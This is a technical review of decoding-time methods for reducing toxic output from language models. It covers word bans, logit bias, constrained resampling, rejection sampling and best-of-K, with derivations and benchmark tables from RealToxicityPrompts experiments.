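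Backtracking cut throughput by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case values, because few real uses would need such a long list. Their faster implementation also loses some speed because it generates text in chunks and searches only after each chunk. A toxicity list would probably slow generation less, since a model writes slurs far less often than the clichés it overuses.

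Paech and colleagues leave suppressing toxic text to future work, and some of their settings would need to change for it. In one test, they asked for a story that used a listed phrase exactly three times. At *s* = 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them freely when the prompt asked for them. That exception is sensible for "tapestry", but a toxicity ban has to hold even when the prompt asks for a slur, so a strict baseline would set *s* to 1. It would also turn on an option, off in the published configuration, that relaxes the sampling filters one by one when they leave no acceptable replacement.

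### How a ban differs from conditioning on clean text

A word ban differs from what statisticians call conditioning, which would produce the texts the model would have written anyway, minus those with a listed word.

Suppose a model starts a sentence with one of two openings, A or B, with equal probability. Opening A leads to a banned word 90% of the time, and B never does. A word ban has no effect until the banned word is about to appear, so the model still starts with A half the time. It then has to continue with one of the unlikely endings that avoid the word.

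Conditioning applies to the whole text. The model chooses A and stays clean with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and chooses B and stays clean with probability 0.5. A's share of all clean texts is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The ban makes A more than five times as common as it is among the model's own clean texts.

The difference follows from how the ban rescales probabilities. At each step, let *Z* be the total probability of the tokens that remain available. The ban divides their probabilities by *Z*, so a clean text *y* of *n* tokens comes out with the probability:

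*p*_ban(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_n)

Conditioning divides *p*(*y*) by the same number for every text, the overall probability that a text is clean. The ban divides it by a product that varies from text to text and is smallest for texts that came close to a listed word. In the example, *Z* is 0.1 at the decisive step after A and 1 throughout B, so the ban favours clean texts with opening A by a factor of 10. Ahmed and colleagues call this kind of masking myopic and describe it as the usual way to enforce any rule on a model's output.

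This matters for toxicity because a sentence is often hostile before it reaches a banned word. Gehman and colleagues looked at prompts that caused every unmodified model they tested to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". Conditioning would make the model less likely to write "full of" itself, but if the phrase is already in the prompt, only the continuation can change.

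Conditioning isn't always preferable to a word ban, especially when the list is badly chosen. If "sex" is on the list, a model under a word ban can still write about a sexual health clinic without using the word. Conditioning would also make the model less likely to write about the clinic at all.

Exact conditioning is hard to compute because choosing the first token correctly requires knowing how likely each candidate is to lead to a listed word later. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a length of 20 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts. A program can avoid this calculation by using rejection sampling, which draws complete texts and discards every one that contains a listed word. In the example, it would keep 55% of its draws. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this method gives the exact distribution but can require a prohibitive number of draws when clean texts are rare.

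### Approximating the exact answer

Ahmed and colleagues developed locally constrained resampling to approximate exact conditioning with a manageable amount of computation. The unmodified model first writes a complete draft, which may contain listed words. For each position in the draft, the program tries other tokens while keeping the rest of the text fixed, and computes how likely each one is given the text before and after it.

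The result is a separate set of probabilities for each position. The program treats the positions as independent, which is an approximation but makes exact conditioning feasible. Suppose " nit" has a probability of 0.5 at one position and "wit" has a probability of 0.8 at the next. Together they form the listed word with a probability of 0.4, so the text is clean with a probability of 0.6. Among clean texts, the probability of " nit" drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or about 0.17. It drops because "wit" would probably have followed, and a word ban can't make that adjustment.

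For a full list, the program does this calculation with a circuit, a diagram that breaks the rule into "and" and "or" conditions. It multiplies probabilities at each "and" and adds them at each "or", then samples a clean text by working back through the diagram. In the paper's example, the draft begins "He's full of" and ends in a swearword, and the revised text says he is employed full time.

Texts produced this way follow the approximation and not the model itself. To correct for that, the program gives each revised text *y*, made from a draft *d*, a weight:

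weight = [ *p*(*y*) × *p*_y(*d*) ] / [ *p*(*d*) × *p*_d(*y* | clean) ]

Here *p* is the model's probability for a text. A subscript marks the approximation built around a particular text, so *p*_y(*d*) is the probability of getting back from the revised text to the draft. A revised text receives a high weight if the model gives it a high probability but the procedure rarely proposes it. The program produces several candidates and draws one with probability proportional to its weight.

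The method never returns a text that contains a listed word. The distribution of its outputs approaches exact conditioning as the number of candidates grows, so in practice the match is approximate.

The method also takes much more computation than a ban. With GPT-2's vocabulary, trying every token at each of 20 positions would produce about a million variants of a single draft. Ahmed and colleagues lacked the computing power for this in their toxicity experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, so they tried only the most likely tokens. They measured lower toxicity than with an ordinary word ban. An earlier alternative, Ctrl-G, uses a simpler statistical model to estimate what is likely to follow, but Ctrl-G is a learned method because developers have to train a new statistical model for each language model.

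### Where developers can still change logits

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has full control over its logits, and the common software has word bans built in. Hugging Face's documentation for version 5.9.0 of its library describes two tools. The bad-words processor takes a list of token sequences and prevents the model from completing any of them. The sequence-bias processor takes a number for each sequence and adds it to the logit of the token that would complete the sequence, so a negative number makes the sequence less likely.

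vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, has its own bad-words code, adapted from Hugging Face's. It likewise checks the preceding tokens and then suppresses the last one.

Methods that neither program includes, such as VOCAB-SHIFT or a ban that compares text, require custom code. NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* documents a common interface for using such code with the serving programs vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang.

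Models available only through a company's servers offer much less control. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting called logit bias. The developer supplies token IDs, each with a value from −100 to 100, and OpenAI adds these values to the tokens' logits before sampling. A value of −100 should ban the token.

The setting applies to individual tokens at every step, regardless of what comes before. It therefore works well for single-token words like " time", but on its own it can block a word of several tokens only by banning one of those tokens everywhere.

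It may also be unavailable on the newest models. The 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists GPT-6 models and states that support for settings varies, particularly among reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to a user's compatibility table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off.

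According to OpenAI's guidance on GPT-6, developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna may therefore accept logit bias when reasoning is off, but a developer would have to send a test request to find out.

Older models that don't reason before answering are a safer choice, although their number is shrinking. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another forum thread, a user found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias, but OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown in July 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in OpenAI's "Once upon a" example, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have no listed shutdown date, although some of their dated versions do. An open-weight model is the better choice for an experiment that other researchers should be able to repeat in a few years.

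## Setting up rejection sampling

Rejection sampling works with any model that can return different texts for the same prompt, including models that run only on a company's servers, because it doesn't need access to logits. The developer has to supply a selection classifier and a rule for deciding which text to return.

### Three procedures

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes the text *x* after a given prompt, and *g*(*x*) the toxicity score that the selection classifier gives to *x*. The simplest procedure uses a threshold *t*:

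1. Draw a complete text *x* from the model.
2. Compute *g*(*x*).
3. If *g*(*x*) is below *t*, return *x*. Otherwise, discard it and go back to step 1.

If no text can pass, this loop never ends. Welbl and colleagues prevent that by also accepting each failing text with a small probability ε. They set ε to 10^−8 in some of their calculations, so a prompt with no passing texts would still take 100 million draws on average. The inequality in their printed algorithm is reversed, so it accepts texts that score at or above the threshold, although a high score means that a text is probably toxic. It should accept texts that score below the threshold, as they describe doing in their experiments.

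Best-of-*K* has no threshold. It always draws *K* texts and returns the one with the lowest score.

Welbl and colleagues combined the two methods for their toxicity measurements. They ran the threshold loop with *t* = 0.01 for at most four draws, and used best-of-4 if none passed. This filters less strictly than best-of-4 alone, because it returns the first text that passes even if a later one would have scored lower.

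To select outputs, they used BERT, an older Google language model, which they trained to classify text on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. They kept the Perspective API for measuring the results. BERT learned to predict the fraction of annotators who had called each comment toxic, so a score of 0.01 means that roughly 1 reader in 100 would call the text toxic. It classified 96.8% of the test comments correctly. Most comments in such collections are harmless and easy to classify, so this accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many toxic texts would pass.

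The program should normally score only the continuation. If the score also covered a toxic prompt, almost every draw would fail, whatever the model wrote. But a continuation can look harmless on its own and still complete an insult that the prompt began.

### The distribution of accepted texts

Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that the procedure accepts *x* once the model has drawn it. With a hard threshold, *c*(*x*) is 1 for scores below *t* and 0 for all others. A single draw produces *x* and passes with probability *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*). Adding this up over all possible texts gives the acceptance rate:

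*Z* = Σ *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)

The procedure returns *x* on draw number *k* if the first *k* − 1 draws fail and the next one produces *x* and passes. The probability of that is (1 − *Z*)^(*k*−1) × *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*). Summing over every possible *k* gives the output distribution *q*:

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) × [1 + (1 − *Z*) + (1 − *Z*)² + …] = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) / *Z*

The last step holds because the series in brackets sums to 1/*Z*. With a hard threshold, every passing text becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/*Z*, so a passing reply that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. A word ban doesn't preserve these ratios.

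Each draw passes with probability *Z*, so it takes 1/*Z* draws on average to get one that passes, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a new distribution *q* is from an old one *p*. It is the average of ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over texts drawn from *q*, and it is zero when the two are identical. With a hard threshold, *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is 1/*Z* for every accepted text, so the divergence is −ln *Z*. At an acceptance rate *Z* of 0.6 it is 0.51, and at 0.05 it is 3.0.

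Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that no distribution that always passes the test is closer to the original model than *q*. If a distribution *r* contains only passing texts, its divergence from the model equals its divergence from *q* plus −ln *Z*. A divergence can't be negative, so the total is smallest when *r* is *q*. They also prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can reproduce *q* exactly in every case. Ordinary fine-tuning, for instance, can make a forbidden text very unlikely, but it never sets the probability to zero.

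The formula for *q* also covers procedures that accept each text with a probability instead of using a hard threshold. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used one to obtain toxic stories from a small model rather than avoid them. They accepted each story with a probability equal to its toxicity score. The average score was 0.010 and the acceptance rate was 0.99%, which agrees with the formula, since *Z* is the average of *c*(*x*). When they used the tenth power of the score as the probability instead, they accepted only 0.06% of draws, or about 1 in 1,700.

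For detoxification, the acceptance probability would be 1 − *g*(*x*). On the same stories, this rule would accept about 99% of draws, but a text with a score of 0.9 would still pass one time in ten. Raising 1 − *g*(*x*) to the tenth power makes the rule stricter, so that a text with a score of 0.01 passes 90% of the time and one with a score of 0.5 passes about once in a thousand. A hard threshold is simpler to report and reproduce, which is a good reason to prefer it in a baseline.

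### How far best-of-*K* moves the model

Best-of-*K* returns *x* when *x* is among the draws and all the others score higher. Let *S*(*x*) be the probability that a single draw has a higher toxicity score than *x*. If no two texts have the same score, the output probability is:

*q*(*x*) = [*S*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)]^*K* − *S*(*x*)^*K*

The first term is the probability that no draw beats *x*, and the second is the probability that every draw is worse than *x*. The difference is the probability that *x* is the best text drawn.

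Papers usually give the divergence of best-of-*K* as ln *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*. To derive this, suppose every text is so improbable that the ranking is effectively continuous. Let *u* be the share of draws that score worse than a given text. For ordinary draws, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *K* draws, its density is *K* × *u*^(*K*−1), so the divergence is the average of ln *K* + (*K* − 1) ln *u* over those best draws. The average of ln *u* over them is −1/*K*, which gives the formula. For *K* = 4, the divergence is 0.64.

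*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression is only an upper bound. It becomes exact in the limit where the probability of every individual text approaches zero and there are no ties. It is a good approximation as long as *K*² times the probability of the most likely text is far below 1.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With *K* = 4, the formula gives 0.64, but the true divergence is 0.46. With *K* = 100, the formula gives 3.6, but the true divergence is only 0.69. In a test on a Google chat model, the formula also gave results well above their more accurate estimates for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers. Twenty-token continuations sampled at temperature 1 rarely repeat, so the formula should be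 accurate for most prompts in RealToxicityPrompts.

Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-*K* with threshold rejection sampling, which they call rewind-and-repeat. One of their measures is the win rate, the probability that the selected text scores better than a fresh draw from the unmodified model, with ties counting half. The win rate is *K*/(*K* + 1) for best-of-*K* when each possible text is improbable, and 1 − *Z*/2 for threshold rejection sampling.

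| Procedure | Average draws | Divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Threshold with acceptance rate 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Threshold with acceptance rate 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Using a threshold improves the score more than best-of-*K* for the same number of draws, but less for the same divergence. However, win rate is a poor goal for detoxification, because lowering a score from 0.03 to 0.02 counts as a win but makes no difference to a reader. A threshold suits detoxification better because sampling stops as soon as the text is clean enough.

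### Two prompts with a cap of four draws

With a cap of *K* draws, the probability that every draw fails is (1 − *Z*)^*K*, and the average number of draws is [1 − (1 − *Z*)^*K*]/*Z*.

With a limit of four draws, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.6 has a 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, chance that every draw fails, and the program makes 1.6 draws on average. For a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.05, that chance is 0.95⁴, or 81%, and the average is 3.7 draws. The program therefore makes more than twice as many draws on the second prompt but returns a passing text only 19% of the time.

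| Acceptance rate | All four draws fail | Average draws, cap of four | Average draws, no cap | Cap needed for under 1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 3.0 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 81% | 3.7 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 3.9 | 100 | 459 |

The procedure multiplies the probability of each passing text by the average number of draws. On the second prompt, passing texts become 3.7 times as common as in the plain model's output. The factor can't exceed the cap *K*, so a cap of four can at most quadruple the share of passing texts, however good the classifier is.

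An acceptance rate averaged over many prompts gives much too low an estimate of the number of draws needed. The two prompts have an average rate of 0.325, which implies about 3 draws per output without a cap. The true average is (1.7 + 20)/2, or about 11, because the difficult prompt takes up nearly all the draws. A developer should therefore estimate the acceptance rate separately for each prompt, or at least report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

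### The limit that classifier errors impose

All of these formulas describe texts that pass the classifier, and some of those texts are toxic. Suppose 20% of the draws for a prompt are toxic, and the classifier passes 10% of the toxic draws and 95% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 draws, 20 toxic and 760 clean texts pass, so the toxic share of accepted text is 20/780, or 2.6%. This share is the same whether a text passes on the first draw or the fiftieth, so allowing more draws can't reduce it.

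Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *a* be the probability that a draw is both good and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. The probability of returning a good text within *N* draws is:

(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The first factor is the share of accepted texts that are good, which does not depend on *N*. The second is the probability that at least one of the *N* draws passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. In the example, *a* is 0.76 and *s* is 0.78, so the first factor is 0.974. The second is already 0.998 after four draws, so more draws would barely help.

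This classifier passes 95% of clean texts and 10% of toxic ones, so it divides the odds that a text is toxic by 9.5. The share of accepted texts that are toxic still depends heavily on the prompt. If 2% of draws are toxic, the share falls to 0.2%, but if 80% are toxic, it falls only to 30%. Rejection sampling with an imperfect classifier is therefore least reliable on the prompts that produce the most toxic text.

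In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same problem in programming. They sampled programs until one passed a set of tests, then checked it against a more thorough set. Problems that took many attempts tended to be harder, and their passing programs were more often wrong. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that had passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when they didn't count the computation used, and for some weak models with a high penalty it was zero.

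A similar calculation applies to toxicity. On the prompt with 80% toxic draws, about 70 of every 100 accepted texts are clean. Returning an accepted text is then better than returning a canned reply only if the harm from a toxic text is less than about 2.4 times the benefit of a clean one. On the prompt with 20% toxic draws, the limit is 38 times. A chatbot for schoolchildren might well return the canned reply on the first prompt and keep sampling on the second.

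Best-of-*K* has a different limit. Iyengar shows that as *K* grows, the quality of its output depends only on the texts with the very best scores. If these are nearly all clean, best-of-*K* can do better than a threshold. But if a classifier gives its lowest toxicity scores to politely worded insults, increasing *K* will produce more of them.

Adding a second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes. Requiring a text to pass two classifiers with the same error rates would reduce the toxic share in the first example from 2.6% to 0.3% if their errors were independent, but would not reduce it if both missed exactly the same toxic texts. Iyengar's data suggest that a large overlap is common. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

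### Choosing the settings

The best way to choose a threshold and a cap is to run a small pilot. For example, a developer could draw 25 texts for each of several hundred prompts, score them all, and ask people to label a sample of both passing and failing texts. The developer can then estimate the acceptance rate, the compute required and the toxic share for any combination of threshold and *K* without generating more text. The pilot prompts should not appear in the final test.

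Iyengar tested this approach on mathematics, science and programming tasks, using a more complex statistical model. Settings chosen from a pilot came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice. Every fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

**Threshold.** A lower threshold rejects more toxic text but also more clean text. If a lower threshold passed only 4% of toxic draws and 60% of clean draws, the toxic share in the 20% example would fall from 2.6% to 1.6%, and the average number of draws would rise from 1.3 to 2.0. A threshold of 0.01 on one classifier may be far stricter than 0.01 on another, so a paper should report the acceptance rate alongside the threshold.

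**Number of draws.** Raising the cap adds little computation on easy prompts, because the program rarely reaches it. At an acceptance rate of 0.6, going from 4 draws to 10 reduces failures from 2.6% to 0.01% and adds less than 0.1 draws on average. At a rate of 0.05, the same change raises the average from 3.7 to 8.0 draws, and 60% of attempts still fail.

If the acceptance rate is very low, adapting the model so that its drafts pass more often may help more than drawing again. GUARD, the method of Kim, Thonet and colleagues, adapts the model by prompting or training and then applies rejection sampling. The final text still always passes, but its distribution is no longer exactly *q*.

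A polite instruction in the prompt takes the least work. Down-weighting listed words also works, and neither method changes the model itself. A strict word ban is riskier here because it removes every text with a listed word, including those the classifier would have accepted.

**Temperature.** The formulas assume independent draws. At a temperature of 0, the program always chooses the most probable token, so all *K* drafts are identical, and if one fails, they all fail. Resetting the random number generator to the same seed before each draw has the same effect. A higher temperature makes the drafts more varied but can make them less coherent.

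**Length.** Long texts fail more often because they have more room for something toxic. If each stretch of 20 tokens passed with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, a 100-token text would pass 59% of the time and a 400-token text only 12%. To produce one accepted text, the model would have to generate an average of about 22 tokens for a 20-token text, 170 for a 100-token text and 3,300 for a 400-token text. In practice, toxic passages tend to cluster, so the number of tokens needed would probably rise less steeply with length.

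One remedy is to select block by block, for example one sentence at a time. Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise best-of-*K* generally achieves a similar balance of score and divergence with a *K* one-tenth as large. However, it chooses each block before generating the text that follows, so it has a similar weakness to a word ban.

**Fallback.** When every draft fails, the program can return the least toxic one, a canned reply or a refusal. On the prompt where 80% of drafts are toxic, all four drafts fail 28% of the time, and about 99% of failing drafts are toxic. Returning the least toxic draft would make nearly half of all outputs toxic. A canned reply would reduce that to 21%, but users would see the same sentence 28% of the time.

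Canned replies also make the method look better on a benchmark than it is, so any result that includes them should state how many there were. Returning the least toxic draft is fairer for a comparison on RealToxicityPrompts, where the task is to continue a text.

**Latency.** Generating drafts one after another saves computation, but a user may have to wait for four full drafts. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that generating drafts in parallel takes little more time than generating one, as long as they fit in the graphics processors' memory. In their experiments, one processor could hold 120 drafts at once.

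For *K* = 4, parallel drawing is therefore usually the better choice in a product. Sequential drawing is better for a large offline benchmark, because it generates an average of 1.6 drafts on an easy prompt, while parallel drawing always generates four. With either method, the program has to hold the text back until the classifier has scored it, so users can't watch the reply appear word by word.

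### Stopping bad drafts early

If the test is a banned-word list, a draft fails as soon as it contains a listed word. The program can stop there and start a new draft without changing the output distribution, because no later text could make the failed draft pass.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) extends this method. The program records every opening it has proved invalid and subtracts that opening's probability from later draws, so the model never produces it again. Suppose 55% of draws pass and 30% begin with the same invalid phrase. After the first such failure, the acceptance rate rises to 0.55/0.70, or 79%. The accepted texts still follow *q* exactly.

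The method needed less computation per valid output than ordinary rejection sampling in experiments that included generating test programs and molecules. It helps little with a toxicity classifier, because the opening of a text rarely proves that the whole will fail.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that applies rejection sampling to single tokens. The program draws a token and checks whether the text can still satisfy the rule. If not, it removes that token from the distribution and draws again. The resulting token has the same distribution as if the program had checked the entire vocabulary and masked every forbidden token, but the program typically checks only two or three. On a pattern-matching task, this took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for full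 masking.

So far this is only a faster way to apply a ban, and it has the same bias towards texts that came close to breaking the rule. To correct the bias, the program estimates *Z* for each token position, here meaning the total probability of the allowed tokens. After accepting a token, it continues drawing until it accepts another, and computes:

estimate of *Z* = (1 − ψ) / (*n* + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and *n* is the number of rejections in both rounds. If the only forbidden token has a probability of 0.6, the true *Z* is 0.4. The estimate is then 0.2 with probability 0.6, 0.5 with probability 0.24 and 1 with probability 0.16, and its average is exactly 0.4. The program develops several drafts at once and uses the estimates to copy promising drafts and drop those that have reached a dead end.

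Lipkin and colleagues compared this full version, using 5 drafts, with drawing 10 complete texts and discarding the invalid ones. The full version was at least as accurate on all five tasks but faster on only two. On database queries, it took 5.3 seconds and reached an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 2.8 seconds and 0.60 for drawing complete texts. The 50-fold saving is therefore relative to full masking, not to rejection sampling of whole texts. For reducing toxicity, the method would be most useful when checking each candidate token takes a lot of computation, which is not the case for an ordinary word ban.

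Sun and colleagues designed speculative rejection for use with classifiers and other scoring models. Their program starts with far more drafts than the processor's memory could hold at full length. When the memory is nearly full, the program scores the unfinished drafts, drops a fixed fraction, such as the worst-scoring half, and continues the rest. It repeats this until the remaining drafts are complete, then returns the one with the best score.

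The method relies on a correlation between partial and final scores. A model asked how to steal money from a bank account might begin by warning that this is illegal or by explaining how hackers usually start. In the paper's example, the warning scored much better both partway through and at the end. In another example with 1,000 drafts, stopping every draft that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens. That is a best case, since the winner can't be known in advance.

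On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, best-of-*K* needed 16 to 32 processors to match the scores that speculative rejection achieved on one. The saving was smaller for a chat model that wrote shorter answers, because there were fewer chances to drop drafts. Sun and colleagues didn't test toxicity, and their comparison used *K* from 120 to 3,840. Dropping two of four drafts halfway through would save only a quarter of the tokens, and when continuations are 20 tokens long, there is hardly any text to judge before a draft is finished.

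Scores on unfinished text can also misjudge the toxicity of the full text. A story might begin with a character shouting an insult and end with an apology, and a classifier could reject the opening but accept the whole story. Stopping early would remove such stories, while ordinary rejection sampling would keep them.

In *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to save the good part of a mediocre draft. Their method ranks the drafts, keeps the best and discards the worst. It cuts each draft in the middle group at the first point where the score drops, then writes a new ending at a higher temperature. If a share *p*_H of drafts is good enough to keep, a share *p*_M is in the middle group, and a rewrite succeeds with probability ρ, the number of drafts needed falls by a factor of 1 + ρ*p*_M/*p*_H.

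Pu and colleagues put this gain at 1.28 to 1.36 under their assumptions. This figure counts fresh drafts but not rewritten endings, so the actual saving in tokens is smaller. They tested the method on reasoning and instruction-following tasks. For toxicity, it has the same drawback as backtracking from a banned phrase, since it keeps openings that tend to lead to abuse.

A more direct solution is to train a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will be safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) blocks every token that would bring the predicted probability of safety below a threshold *c*. If the predictions were perfect, this rule would limit how often the filter interferes with a text that would have been safe anyway. For example, if 80% of the model's outputs were safe on every prompt and *c* were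 0.2, the filter would affect at most about 6% of the safe ones. Real predictions are imperfect, so the method adjusts *c* on a separate set of safe outputs to restore the guarantee. Value-filtered decoding needs a trained classifier, so it is a learned method rather than a version of the baseline.

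## Measuring how much toxicity is removed and what gets through

A word ban removes only a small part of a model's toxic output, while rejection sampling with four draws removes most of what a toxicity classifier can detect. The main evidence comes from three experiments on RealToxicityPrompts, none of which tested both baselines on the same model.

### GPT-2 with a word ban and with further training

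Gehman and colleagues compared a word ban and VOCAB-SHIFT on GPT-2 with three learned methods. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues GPT-2's ordinary training on the same non-toxic documents used to train VOCAB-SHIFT. Attribute conditioning continues training on documents that start with a marker labelling them toxic or non-toxic, then adds the non-toxic marker to the start of every prompt. PPLM leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and uses a small trained classifier to push the model's internal activations towards non-toxic text at every generation step.

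| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Word ban | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| VOCAB-SHIFT | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| DAPT | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
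| PPLM (10 continuations) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

In Gehman and colleagues' results, vocabulary shifting (VOCAB-SHIFT) does about as well as the word ban, and both are far behind DAPT. VOCAB-SHIFT does slightly better than the ban on toxicity probability with prompts, but slightly worse without a prompt and on expected maximum toxicity for toxic prompts. These results don't support the claim in their discussion that vocabulary shifting is one of the three methods with the lowest toxicity. Attribute conditioning does a little worse than the word ban on toxic prompts, even though it involves retraining the model.

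The word ban lowers the toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.81, but this drop of 7 points understates its effect because a prompt counts against a method if any one of 25 continuations is toxic. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic text, 8.1% of continuations would be toxic without the ban and 6.4% with it, a fall of about a fifth. Prompts do differ, so this is only a rough conversion.

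PPLM's 0.49 is not comparable with the other figures. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and tested it on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000. They also ran it on a larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters instead of 124 million, and sampled from the ten most probable tokens instead of using nucleus sampling.

Using the larger model makes little difference on toxic prompts. In a separate test of the two unmodified models, toxicity probability on these prompts was 0.87 for the small model and 0.85 for the larger one. The number of continuations matters much more. With PPLM, 51% of toxic prompts produced no toxic text in 10 continuations, which gives a toxicity probability of 0.49. If all prompts were equally risky, 0.51^2.5, or 19%, would produce none in 25 continuations, and toxicity probability would be 0.81. Differences in risk between prompts lower that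 figure, so the toxicity probability for 25 continuations is between 0.49 and 0.81.

DAPT's 0.59 falls inside that range, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is better on toxic prompts. For non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives PPLM a range of 0.17 to 0.37. The whole range is below the word ban's 0.43, so PPLM probably beats the ban, unless the different sampling method accounts for the gap.

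For 327 of the 100,000 prompts, every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of about 0.9.

### Rejection sampling on a 1.4-billion-parameter model

Welbl and colleagues applied rejection sampling, with at most four draws per output, to a model they had trained on C4. They compared rejection sampling with PPLM and with training new models on C4 after filtering out toxic documents. The strictest filter kept only documents with a toxicity score of at most 0.05, which made up 22% of C4. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations, first for the standard 20 tokens and then for texts of up to 100 tokens, cut at the last complete sentence.

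| Method | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Rejection sampling and PPLM | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
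| Rejection sampling and strictest filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On the standard test, rejection sampling beat both alternatives, even though the training-data filter had an advantage. Welbl and colleagues filtered the training documents with the Perspective API, which also measured the results, but used a separate BERT classifier to choose among the sampled outputs. On longer texts, the strictest filter did slightly better than rejection sampling on toxic prompts and slightly worse on non-toxic ones. Combining rejection sampling with filtering gave much lower toxicity than either alone, so they evidently remove partly different texts.

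PPLM did much worse here than in the GPT-2 experiment. Its figure of 0.76 comes from a different model and different settings, but it is also based on 25 continuations per prompt and is near the upper end of the range calculated above. This suggests that the small number of continuations made PPLM look better than it should have in the earlier results.

Rejection sampling cut toxicity probability by 89% on non-toxic prompts but by only 64% on toxic ones, where failed draws and classifier errors are more common. Welbl and colleagues capped draws at four to save computation, so their results don't show how much of the remaining 0.31 a higher cap would remove. Anyone repeating the experiment can find out by reporting toxicity separately for outputs that passed the threshold and outputs that were only the least toxic of four failures.

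The baselines can be roughly compared across the two experiments. On toxic prompts, the unmodified models score almost the same, 0.88 and 0.87, while the word ban lowers the score to 0.81 and rejection sampling lowers it to 0.31. Welbl and colleagues copied the GPT-2 figures from the earlier paper instead of scoring the texts again, and the Perspective API may have changed in between. This is a known problem, and *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) relied mainly on a different classifier because of doubts about whether Perspective results could be reproduced. But a new version of the classifier could not explain a gap of 50 points.

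### The same kind of ban on Llama 3

Ahmed and colleagues tested an ordinary word ban and their own locally constrained resampling on Llama 3 8B, with the same list for both.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 7.6% | 0.43 |
| Word ban | 32.4% | 6.9% | 0.40 |
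| Locally constrained resampling | 28.0% | 6.4% | 0.37 |

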